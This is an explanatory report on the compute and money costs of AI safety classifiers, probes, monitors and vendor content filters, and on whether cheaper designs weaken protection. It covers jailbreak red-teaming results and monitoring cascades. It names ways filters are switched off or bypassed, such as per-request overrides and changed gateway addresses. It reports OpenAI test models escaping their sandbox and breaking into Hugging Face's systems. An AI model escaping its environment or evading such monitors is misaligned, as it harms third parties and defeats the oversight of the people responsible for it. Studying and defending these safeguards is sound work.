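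This time Meta has published a comparison of how well the two methods work. The company says its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and find 10 percent more violations. Employees quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) describe "skeleton teams" and software that handles nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and say wrong decisions are now harder for users to correct.

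Removal counts can't settle this dispute, because Meta also changed what it tries to remove. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised fewer mistaken removals. Deletions for hateful conduct then fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, according to Human Rights Myanmar. Results for each language would show whether the software is worse than people at reviewing posts in Burmese or Amharic, which is possible even if Meta's test results are accurate, because they are averages.

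## How AI laboratories made their classifiers cheaper

In the Facebook note, savings were to come mainly from reviewing fewer posts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also had an expensive safeguard, but its engineers cut the cost by redesigning the check. The original version, Constitutional Classifiers, used about 23 percent more computing and refused 0.38 percent of requests in live use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write that this "limited the deployment viability" of the system. All of them work at Anthropic, so the company itself has confirmed that cost and refusals made the safeguard harder to deploy.

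At those rates, running the original classifiers on the assistant in the worked example would cost $23,000 a month, and they would refuse 38,000 of its 10 million requests. If nearly all of those refusals were mistakes, they would cost another $19,000 at the earlier rate of 50 cents each. Cheaper computing would therefore have addressed only about half of the total cost.

The classifiers are trained to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude is already trained to refuse requests for such help, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past that training. Anthropic generates the classifiers' training examples using a "constitution", a set of written rules about what counts as harmful.

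### A stronger check that cost more

Anthropic's first change increased the computing its safeguard used by 50 percent. The original system had one classifier for questions and another for answers. The answer classifier had no access to the question, so it missed some harmful answers that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the question while Claude is still writing.

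To compare the two designs, Anthropic offered rewards to red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They looked for a single method that would get Claude to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight and each answer had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries against the original design and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate per query.

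Anthropic's engineers first improved the protection and then looked for a cheaper way to provide it. A team that only wanted to save money would have skipped the improvement.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

They found part of the saving in a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a large classifier, which decides whether to stop the answer. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, and it passes on about 10 percent of exchanges. If checking everything with the large classifier costs 1, then:

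```
cost of the cascade      = 1/3 + (10% × 1) ≈ 0.43
small classifier's share = 0.33 ÷ 0.43     ≈ 77%
```

If the $20,000 classifier in the worked example is the large one, the cascade would cost about $8,700 a month, made up of $6,700 for the small classifier and $2,000 for the large one.

The small classifier can raise many false alarms without bothering users, because a flagged exchange only goes to the large classifier for a closer look. But if the small classifier clears a harmful exchange, the large one never checks it. If the large classifier alone would stop 100 harmful outputs and the small one passes on 97 of them, the cascade stops 97. A team can recover some of the missing three by lowering the small classifier's threshold for flagging, but if it then passes on 20 percent of exchanges instead of 10, the cost rises from 0.43 to 0.53. Anthropic set the small classifier to flag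 the vast majority of the harmful examples from its earlier red-teaming.

The cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from Anthropic rebuilding its large classifier on a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and making the surrounding software more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that the updated large classifier alone used a third as much computing as the old one, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. This is lower than the 2.3 calculated above, though rounding in the published figures could explain much of the difference. With either figure, a company could have made most of the saving without checking any exchange less thoroughly.

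Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 queries against the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of their attacks got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's answers. Experts outside the reward programme did find such attacks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Reusing numbers the model has already computed

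Passing on fewer exchanges could not have saved much more, because the company in the worked example would still pay $6,700 to run the small classifier even if it passed on nothing. Anthropic needed a cheaper way to screen, and it used an activation probe.

Anthropic chose the simplest kind, a linear probe, which weights and adds up the numbers from every layer of the main model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the work for a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and compare it with running a separate model with 4 billion parameters:

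```
probe:           46 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 ≈ 377,000 operations per token
separate model:  4 billion parameters × 2      ≈ 8 billion operations per token
```

The factor of 2 is there because each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. Although the separate model is small by current standards, it does about 21,000 times as much arithmetic as the probe.

In earlier work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the main model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

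A probe that runs while the model is still writing must be trained carefully, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, and an exchange can be harmless for several paragraphs before it becomes harmful. A simple training method would teach the probe to flag the harmless opening. Anthropic's method gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the opening has little effect. It also averages the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't stop an answer. The probes that used both techniques let the fewest attacks through.

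On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions, which would be a serious drawback if it were used alone. But the probe and the large classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange. When it sends one to the large classifier, the system bases its decision on both scores, weighting the probe's at 55 percent and the large classifier's at 45 percent.

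Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade formula gives a cost of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier 0.43. This matches the eightfold saving Anthropic reports.

### Four systems compared

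Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs:

| System | Computing used, with the original system as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

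The 3.5 in the last row means that the new system uses 3.5 percent as much computing as the original classifiers did, not that it adds 3.5 percent to the cost of running Claude. If the original classifiers added 23 percent, the new ones add about 0.8 percent, or roughly $800 a month in the worked example instead of $23,000. This estimate is rough because the systems protected different versions of Claude, but it is fairly close to the 0.3 percent that Google measured for its bounds checks.

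Most of the fall in refusal rates came before the redesign. Anthropic describes a fall from 0.38 percent of requests to 0.05 percent, but its later version of the original design already refused only 0.073 percent. The final system refuses more requests than the cascade of two classifiers, about 5,000 in 10 million compared with 3,600.

The final system's vulnerability rate is based on a single discovery. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. If it had been as weak as the original, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate.

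Anthropic also changed the contest for the two cascades, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving red-teamers sample questions to practise on. Those changes should have made successful attacks more likely, so they probably don't explain the lower rates. The figures support the conclusion that Anthropic made its classifiers far cheaper without making them weaker. They don't show that the probe made them stronger, since most of the measured gain came with the expensive exchange classifier.

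### Google's probes and long prompts

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for its Gemini models, but found that probes can fail on long prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. Having an equally capable second model read every request could double the cost of the service. The best probes performed about as well as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

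Many probes score a prompt by averaging over its tokens, which can hide a short harmful passage in a long document. If 50 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.005 in one of 10,000, so the probe would need an extremely low threshold to flag the longer prompt. Another common type of probe, which uses a weighted average, raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

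Training the probes on long prompts would have been more than ten times as expensive, so the researchers designed a new type, called MultiMax. It contains several small detectors, and each one outputs its highest score from anywhere in the prompt, so harmless text around a harmful passage no longer lowers the result. MultiMax classified long prompts more accurately than the earlier types, even though its training examples were short.

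Google's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. It uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and otherwise sends the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that Flash received roughly 2 percent of the prompts. The error rate was lowest when Flash received about 8 percent, though the margins of error are wide. The researchers' measure of error gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. A company more worried about missed attacks could weight the errors differently and choose another setting.

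Google has since put probes into live versions of Gemini. In January 2026, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, noted that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind were using cascades that start with a probe. Kramár and colleagues caution that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting to the defence. Probes do cut costs, and the more expensive classifiers they replace may have the same weakness.

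### What a probe costs on real hardware

A probe appears to add almost no computation when only its operations are counted. In November 2026, researchers at the AI company Reflection AI measured how a probe runs on actual processors. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes their probe for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters that uses about 23 billion of them for each token. The probe needs about 688,000 operations per token, roughly 0.0015 percent of Beam's arithmetic.

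The slowdown was much larger than that. The researchers ran Beam on four graphics processors with 64 simultaneous users, and the software released each token only after the probe had scored it.

| Measurement | No probe | Probe shares a processor | Probe has its own processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of total output | – | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time to finish a response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

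When the probe shared a processor, the median wait for the first token also rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The probe does little arithmetic, but the software has to move data to it, schedule its work and wait for its scores.

Keeping the loss to 0.6 percent required a fifth processor, which is 25 percent more hardware. Output per processor fell by about 20 percent, so the setup that looks cheaper by total output is the more expensive one. A single scoring processor might be able to serve several copies of Beam, which would spread its cost, but in the benchmark each copy had its own.

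A probe can slow a service noticeably if the software holds back every token until the probe has checked it, though a trace may show only a slower model.

### More accurate at what?

The same researchers report that their probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for Kimi K3, a large language model instructed to look for them. They set both to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in a calibration set. This suggests that a cheaper safeguard can also work better, but how much better depends on what a company needs to detect.

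The probe and Kimi K3 were almost equal at detecting whether a session contained harm anywhere, flagging 94.1 percent and 92.6 percent of harmful sessions respectively. Under a stricter limit of 1 percent on false alarms, the probe flagged 80.2 percent and Kimi K3 flagged 64.9 percent. The probe's main strength is finding where the harm occurs, which matters if the company wants to interrupt a session at the right moment. But it also flagged 10.8 percent of harmless passages, compared with 7.2 percent for Kimi K3.

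Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary work. It flagged 0.03 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate collection, while the probe flagged 0.56 percent. On standalone requests, all three language models in the study distinguished harmful from harmless more reliably than the probe when false alarms had to stay low. The language models had general training and a set of instructions, while the probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages about cyber misuse. A language model with the same special training might have done better than the probe in more of the comparisons.

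Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. With the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded undetected fell from 8.27 percent to 0.56 percent, but 16 of 88 harmful tasks still had at least one successful attack that the probe missed. The attacker had not known about the probe, so had no chance to work around it.

A company needs access to a model's internal activations to build a probe. Reflection AI has published instructions for adding its probe to two widely used programs for running models, which should help companies that host their own. A company that rents a model through an API doesn't have this access, so it has to rely on its supplier or on commercial filters.

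### OpenAI's more expensive reader

OpenAI has been willing to use much more compute for some checks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of total compute.

Safety Reasoner costs more than an ordinary classifier, but it lets OpenAI change its rules quickly because staff can edit the written policy that the model uses. An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled, so a new rule requires new examples and more training. OpenAI found, however, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the public version of Safety Reasoner.

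OpenAI also controls cost with a cascade. In subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers flag content on the subject for Safety Reasoner to review. Anthropic's classifiers detect signs of an attack instead of a topic. Filtering by topic probably sends more harmless content to review, such as a student's homework on viruses, which may be one reason for OpenAI's higher costs.

OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so users don't have to wait for it, and can still intervene if it finds something unsafe. For images and videos from its Sora 2 model, OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to check the output step by step and block unsafe results in real time.

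When OpenAI launches a model, it often begins with stricter policies and a relatively large amount of computing for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks in real use. This could be a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, since a company knows least about a model at launch and can later drop the checks that turn out to be unnecessary. But the same schedule would also suit a company that wanted to make a good impression at launch and save money afterwards. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how much harmful content the system caught before and after each adjustment, which OpenAI's post doesn't report.

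### A newer figure of 20 percent

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own models, mostly during training and testing, for behaviour such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The system uses about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors, though the proportion varies widely between tasks.

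The system starts with activation probes on every token, as Anthropic's does. The probes pass possible problems to a series of more powerful AI investigators, which read the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. Since the probes use little compute, the investigators must account for most of the 20 percent. A safeguard with an efficient first stage can still use a lot of compute if the company decides to investigate many cases in depth.

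In 2026, OpenAI expanded a safeguard despite a large and visible cost. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. The following month, OpenAI said that it now required monitoring for all training and testing with tools in its more capable models. It had also paused some training for two weeks.

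The break-in probably made the benefit of monitoring much easier to see. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, though it had shown how urgent they were. The company had another reason to act, since it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability.

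OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI therefore bears the cost, and the monitoring uses processors that could otherwise be training models. The people who allocate OpenAI's computing will see that cost.

The laboratories measure overhead in different ways. Putting the figures on the same basis, as extra computing on top of what the main model uses, makes them easier to compare:

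| Safeguard | Published figure | Approximate extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original classifiers | 23% extra | 23% |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own models | 20% of the computing it monitors | 20% |
| OpenAI's Safety Reasoner | Up to 16% of total compute | Up to 19% |
| Reflection AI's probe on a shared processor | 4.8% less output | 5% |
| Anthropic's cascade starting with a probe | 3.5% of the original classifiers | 0.8% |

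The conversion for Safety Reasoner assumes that "total compute" means the compute for the main model and the safety reasoning together. On that assumption, OpenAI used almost as large a share of compute for safety reasoning in some launches as the share that had limited the use of Anthropic's classifiers. Laboratories evidently do not give up on a safeguard at a fixed percentage.

### Did the pressure to save weaken protection?

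Anthropic's engineers could see what their classifiers cost and act on it, but they could also measure the benefit. They could compare each new design's rate of successful attacks with the previous design's, so they would have noticed if a cheaper classifier let more attacks through. The visible cost therefore probably didn't lead to cuts in protection, since the argument that it would assumes the benefit goes unmeasured. Anthropic's published safety commitments may also have made it harder to drop the classifiers altogether.

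Cheaper classifiers are also less tempting to cut. In a cascade that starts with a probe, nearly all the cost comes from running the large classifier on the exchanges the probe passes on. A team could halve that cost by raising one threshold so that the probe passes on 2.75 percent of exchanges instead of 5.5. Users would not notice, and some harmful exchanges would escape the closer check. But if the large classifier costs $0.002 per exchange, the cascade for the assistant in the worked example costs only about $1,100 a month, and the change would save $550. A similar change to a system with 20 percent overhead could save $10,000.

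The published cases may give too favourable a picture, because a laboratory has much more reason to describe a redesign that cut costs and kept attackers out than one that saved money by missing more attacks. All of the authors were also assessing their own employers' systems.

### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders can test some of these claims by attacking the classifiers. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI have red-teamed versions of Anthropic's system. If a laboratory secretly weakened a classifier, repeated tests might reveal it.

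People outside the companies cannot see how much computing the classifier uses or what happens in live traffic. Only Anthropic can confirm that the probe forwarded 5.5 percent of exchanges in December 2025, and only OpenAI knows which launches reached 16 percent and how far the share fell afterwards. A refusal rate of 0.05 percent also does not show how many of those refusals were correct or how many harmful exchanges got through.

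Even the laboratories would struggle to count the harmful exchanges their classifiers miss, because a small random sample of cleared exchanges would rarely include one. They would learn more by regularly feeding known attacks into the live system and counting how many get through. These tests would also catch faults in the software around the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that such faults can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak, however good the classifier is.

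OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. With access to the right records, assessors like these could find out whether later relaxing the stricter launch policies weakened protection or only removed unnecessary checks.

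## Content filters in companies that build on AI models

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could redesign their classifiers because they own the models. Most companies that build on AI rent a model and use filters from its supplier or another vendor. These filters screen for similar content, such as violence, hate and sexual material, but vendors charge for them differently. Microsoft builds one into the models it hosts, OpenAI offers one for free, Amazon charges by the amount of text, and Cloudflare runs a second model on the customer's account. The vendor's pricing therefore partly determines whether a customer sees its safeguard as a cost.

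### How vendors charge for filters

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a filter checks the questions sent to GPT models and their answers by default, at no separate charge. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the customer still pays for a question that the filter blocks. When the filter stops an answer partway, the customer also pays for the part already written. The bill includes these charges but doesn't list the filter separately.

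Microsoft also sells a separate filter that can check text from any source. Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane* defines the billing unit as a text record of up to 1,000 characters. A 7,500-character text counts as eight records and a 500-character text as one. A free version covers 5,000 records a month, which is enough for testing but not for a busy service.

OpenAI's moderation service scores a text for several kinds of harm and leaves the customer to decide what to do. OpenAI made the service free to developers in 2022 and kept it free when releasing a new moderation model in September 2024.

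Amazon's cloud division, AWS, charges for filters on its Bedrock service in text units of up to 1,000 characters. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced that content filters would cost 80 percent less, or $0.15 per 1,000 units. A filter that keeps a chatbot off forbidden topics now costs the same again. The $0.15 price still applied in May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*

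The filter in Cloudflare's AI gateway sends text to Llama Guard 3 8B, which runs on Workers AI, Cloudflare's AI service. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, last updated in August 2026, the customer pays for that usage and can track it on the Workers AI dashboard.

### The same traffic under each price

The assistant in the worked example answers 10 million requests a month. If a typical question has 400 characters and a typical answer 1,600, each request contains three billing units, one for the question and two for the answer:

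```
Amazon:                      10 million × 3 ÷ 1,000 × $0.15 = $4,500
Microsoft's separate filter: 10 million × 3 ÷ 1,000 × $0.38 = $11,400
```

The $0.38 comes from a volunteer on Microsoft's support forum in August 2025, so it is less certain than Amazon's price.

The cost of a second model depends on which model the company chooses. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list for August 2026 covers both specialised guard models and general-purpose ones. The table assumes that the second model checks the question and the answer separately, reading 500 tokens of instructions and writing 100 tokens for each check.

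| Filter | How the customer pays | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's built-in filter | Within the model price | No separate charge |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free | $0 |
| GPT OSS Safeguard 20B, a guard model | By the token | $1,450 |
| Amazon's content filter | By the text unit | $4,500 |
| Microsoft's separate filter | By the text record | $11,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model | By the token | $148,500 |

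Cloudflare's filter also uses a second model, Llama Guard 3 8B. Its cost depends on the Workers AI token price, but the model is small, so the bill should be much closer to $1,450 than to $148,500.

A company that uses its most capable model to check everything could pay more for the filter than for the $100,000 assistant. Switching to a specialised guard model would cut the filter's cost by about 99 percent.

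Prices can also change without any change in the safeguard. Before December 2024, Amazon's filter would have cost $22,500 for this traffic, slightly more than the $20,000 classifier in the worked example. In December the price fell to a fifth of that, but a manager who had rejected the filter in November might never have checked again. Prices also vary by location. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists a price of about €0.26 per 1,000 units in Amazon's separate European cloud, or about €7,800 a month for the same traffic.

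Azure's built-in filter is included in the model price, so a customer can't save money by switching it off, and the argument about visible costs doesn't apply. The customer might still weaken the filter to reduce delay. Microsoft estimates that each point at which a filter checks text adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. Cloudflare says its filter adds about 500 milliseconds per request, which would nearly double the assistant's 600-millisecond delay.

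### A customer questions the cost of safety

In August 2025 a Microsoft customer noticed that content safety cost ten times as much as everything else on the bill combined. In *Why are Content Safety input tokens so expensive?*, Dziaugys (2025) asked whether this was normal, how to find out what had used the tokens, and how to reduce the cost.

Sina Salam, the volunteer who gave the $0.38 price, suggested shortening the text, combining short messages into one request and turning off unneeded categories. A month later Nikhil Jha, an Accenture employee who moderates the forum for Microsoft, explained that the customer could stop the charges by unticking a feature called "Risk and Safety." Jha also suggested checking the question or the answer but not both, reusing earlier verdicts on identical messages, and checking only a sample of low-risk traffic.

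Some of this advice, such as reusing the verdict on an identical message when the context is also the same, would save money without weakening the check. Checking only a sample of messages would weaken it, and unticking the feature would remove it. Neither Salam nor Jha asked what the application did, or suggested finding out what the check had caught before cutting it back.

The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Jha called the charges "Safety Evaluation Input Tokens," which suggests they came from a tool that scores answers for testing, not from the filter that blocks them. If so, a customer who turned the tool off would have lost evidence about safety but kept the filter. Dziaugys also never reported back, so the thread doesn't show whether the customer removed anything.

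### Filtering an answer while it appears

Most chatbots stream their answers, so users see the words as the model writes them. This conflicts with filtering, because a filter can't judge a whole answer until the model has finished it.

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and needs four seconds for an answer of 400 tokens. A filter that takes 0.1 seconds can run at three different times:

| When the filter runs | Wait for the first words | What can go wrong |
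|---|---|---|
| After the whole answer | 4.1 seconds | The user may think the service has stalled |
| After every 50 tokens | 0.6 seconds | The opening of a harmful answer may pass |
| Alongside the answer | Almost none | The user may read harmful text before the filter reacts |

By default, Microsoft's filter holds back each chunk of text until it has checked it, so the answer arrives in bursts. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which lets text through without delay and stops the answer if it finds a violation. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

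A thousand characters is roughly 170 words, or 2.5 seconds of writing at the speed in this example. Many chatbot answers are shorter than that, so a user could receive all of a harmful answer before the warning. Microsoft strongly recommends that the customer's software act on the warning, for example by removing the text from the screen. Removing it helps if the user hasn't finished reading, but doesn't affect text already copied or passed to another program.

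The asynchronous filter saves no money, because Microsoft charges for tokens the same way in both modes. The customer gives up some protection only to gain speed. Microsoft suggests the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal programming tools, where a few seconds of exposure would probably do little harm. The choice can also affect copyright coverage, because Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* excludes protected text that the asynchronous filter flags only after releasing it.

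Microsoft has made this trade-off easier to choose. It at first limited the asynchronous filter to approved customers with certain kinds of use (Zarfati, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, 2023). The following year it opened the filter to all Azure OpenAI customers (Microsoft, *Announcing key updates to Responsible AI features and content filters*).

Amazon offers a similar choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back chunks until it has scanned them, and notes that this mode is more accurate than the asynchronous one.

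Cloudflare's filter doesn't support streaming, and how it handles a request to stream depends on the web address the software uses. At one address, the gateway holds back the answer until it is complete, checks it and delivers it all at once. At the other, the gateway checks the answer and logs the result, but the user receives the full answer even if the customer has set the filter to block. The filter still blocks harmful questions at both addresses. A developer who changed the address to get streaming back could therefore remove the protection on answers without changing the filter's settings, and the log would continue to record the result of each check.

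### Who can switch a filter off

Among these four vendors, only Microsoft requires approval before a customer can switch off its main filter.

| Filter | Who can weaken or remove it | Vendor approval |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, main harm categories | A customer's account owner can make them more lenient | Needed to switch them off |
| Azure, jailbreak and copyright checks | A customer's account owner | Not needed |
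| Amazon's content filter | A developer who can edit the call to the model | Not needed |
| OpenAI's moderation service | A developer who can edit the application | Not needed |
| Cloudflare's filter | Anyone who can change the gateway's settings | Not needed |

The main categories in Azure's content filter are violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. By default, the filter blocks content of medium or high severity. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* explains that any customer can set it to block only high-severity content, but that switching it off requires approval. Only "managed customers" may apply, and Microsoft is not accepting new ones, so most customers cannot turn the filter off. The lenient setting probably saves no time, because the classifiers still have to score the text, so customers are more likely to choose it to reduce false alarms than to save time.

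Companies can keep a good record of changes to their Azure filters. Microsoft stores the filter settings as a named resource and provides templates for writing them as code, including the choice of an asynchronous filter. Colleagues can then review a change before it takes effect and look it up years later, much as engineers can look up Canonical's decision on processor protections.

But Azure also lets software specify a different filter for a single request, overriding the usual one. If someone has created a lenient filter for testing, a developer could use it in a live application by adding one line of code, and the main settings would look the same as before.

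Amazon's filter is easy to lose in a similar way. AWS explains that it works when a call to the model refers to it. A developer who rewrites the call and omits the reference therefore removes the check, though the filter stays in the company's list of filters. An administrator can prevent this with an access rule that rejects calls without a filter, but someone has to set that up.

The separate charge makes it easier to notice when a filter has been disconnected by accident. If a developer did this to Amazon's filter in the worked example, the next bill would fall by $4,500, and a cost manager might ask why. If the filter were free or included in the model price, the bill would not change, so nobody would get this warning.

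Customers can turn on Cloudflare's filter with a few clicks and set it to block, flag or ignore each category of harm, according to the company's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*. If Workers AI doesn't respond, a filter set to block stops the request, while a filter set only to flag lets it through unchecked.

Microsoft lets Copilot Chat users turn off protection against harmful content within a conversation if an administrator has allowed it. Microsoft's stated reason is that some people need to summarise or analyse offensive material for their work, not that the filter is slow.

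### Has any company switched a filter off to save time or money?

No company appears to have said publicly that it permanently switched off an AI content filter because of cost or delay, but there is evidence of pressure to do so, some of it from Microsoft. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide to making Azure faster, says that filters add delay and that disabling them in some lower-risk uses "might be worth exploring."

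Developers have reached similar conclusions. In May 2023 an Azure customer complained that answers arrived in blocks of text instead of streaming smoothly (陆, 2023, *problem with streaming chat api*). Another user blamed the filter and suggested applying to disable it, and six people marked the reply as helpful. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, now includes a milder fix from users, which is to make the filter asynchronous.

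*Azure GPT4o stream sends chunks at once in a short time* (김, 2024) describes the closest thing to a documented removal of a content filter. A chat service's answers kept freezing for one or two seconds, so the developer disabled the filter, but the freezes continued. They stopped after the team upgraded another program that handled its requests to Azure. The post doesn't mention whether the team turned the filter back on, or whether real users were affected in the meantime.

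This was a test by one developer, so it can't show how common removals are, but it shows how a filter can be blamed for a delay it didn't cause. Better timing data would have shown that the other program caused the delay, and the team would have had no reason to change the filter.

The lack of better cases is only weak evidence that removals are rare, because removals can go unreported. McAfee learned that administrators had disabled firewall features only by asking them. Microsoft is in a good position to find out how common filter removals are, because it can see which customers have applied to switch filters off and which have chosen the asynchronous mode. Those records would need careful interpretation, since some customers apply because the filter blocks legitimate work.

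### DoorDash's SafeChat

Companies are more willing to describe how they made a filter cheaper. DoorDash, an American delivery company, checks the messages between customers and its couriers, called Dashers. Its engineer Bruna Pereira has described the system in a post on the company's blog (Pereira, 2025, *SafeChat*) and in a conference talk published in August 2026 (Pereira, 2026, *SafeChat*).

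DoorDash handles more than 4 million chat messages a day and wants to check each one before delivering it. Its business staff first proposed sending every message to a large language model. The engineers rejected this because each call would take 2 to 10 seconds on average and DoorDash would have to pay for 4 million calls a day. The company never ran that version, so the exact cost is unknown.

Based on Amazon's price list, checking 120 million messages a month with GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced model, would cost roughly $132,000. This assumes each check reads 320 tokens, mostly instructions, and returns 30. Amazon's content filter would cost roughly $18,000, because it bills even a message as short as "ok" as a full text unit.

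The engineers began by measuring the problem. They spent about six weeks collecting data while a free moderation service scored messages in the background, and found that only a small single-digit percentage were unsafe. That made a cascade attractive. The first version had three layers, and DoorDash later replaced the first two with a classifier of its own, trained on about 10 million results from the earlier system. If the published percentages refer to all messages, the daily traffic looked roughly like this:

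| Layer | Messages checked in the first version | Messages checked in the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Free moderation service | 4,000,000 | – |
| DoorDash's own classifier | – | 4,000,000 |
| Fast language model | 400,000 | – |
| Precise language model | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The most expensive model checked about 0.2 percent of messages in both versions, so the saving came from eliminating about 400,000 daily calls to the fast model. The new classifier responds to most messages in under 300 milliseconds, but the few it passes on can take up to three seconds.

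In the 2026 talk, Pereira gave a looser figure, saying that less than 10 percent of messages reach the language model. If the true share were close to 10 percent, DoorDash would be making 50 times as many calls as the blog post implies, and at the prices in the estimate above they would cost $13,200 a month instead of $264. Pereira may have been rounding generously, or DoorDash may have made its classifier more cautious since the post.

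DoorDash still pays for the servers that run its classifier, which Pereira describes as having no cost per call, and it had trained nine versions by the time of the talk. Instead of charges that rise with every message, the company now has costs that are mostly fixed and spread across its own servers and staff. This is cheaper at DoorDash's volume, but it probably also makes SafeChat's total cost harder to see.

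The cheap layer also let through abusive messages that used abbreviations, which the language model might have understood. DoorDash learned about such gaps when complaints reached its safety staff, and Pereira's team retrained the classifier on more examples. That process would have missed abuse that customers and couriers didn't report.

DoorDash tested an outside service for filtering images in shadow mode for two weeks and rejected it because of false alarms. The replacement was more accurate, faster and cheaper, though it still adds about 500 milliseconds. Phone calls are harder to filter, because the other person has heard an insult by the time software has analysed it. DoorDash can then only end the call or prevent further contact. Asynchronous text filters have much the same limitation.

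DoorDash reports that incidents fell by about half after it introduced SafeChat. In the talk, Pereira applies this figure to verbal abuse incidents, while the blog post limits it to low- or medium-severity incidents. Other changes at DoorDash could account for part of the fall. The figure also compares SafeChat with having no such system, and DoorDash has not published a comparison between the two versions. Its claim that the cheaper version doesn't sacrifice safety is therefore plausible but unproven.

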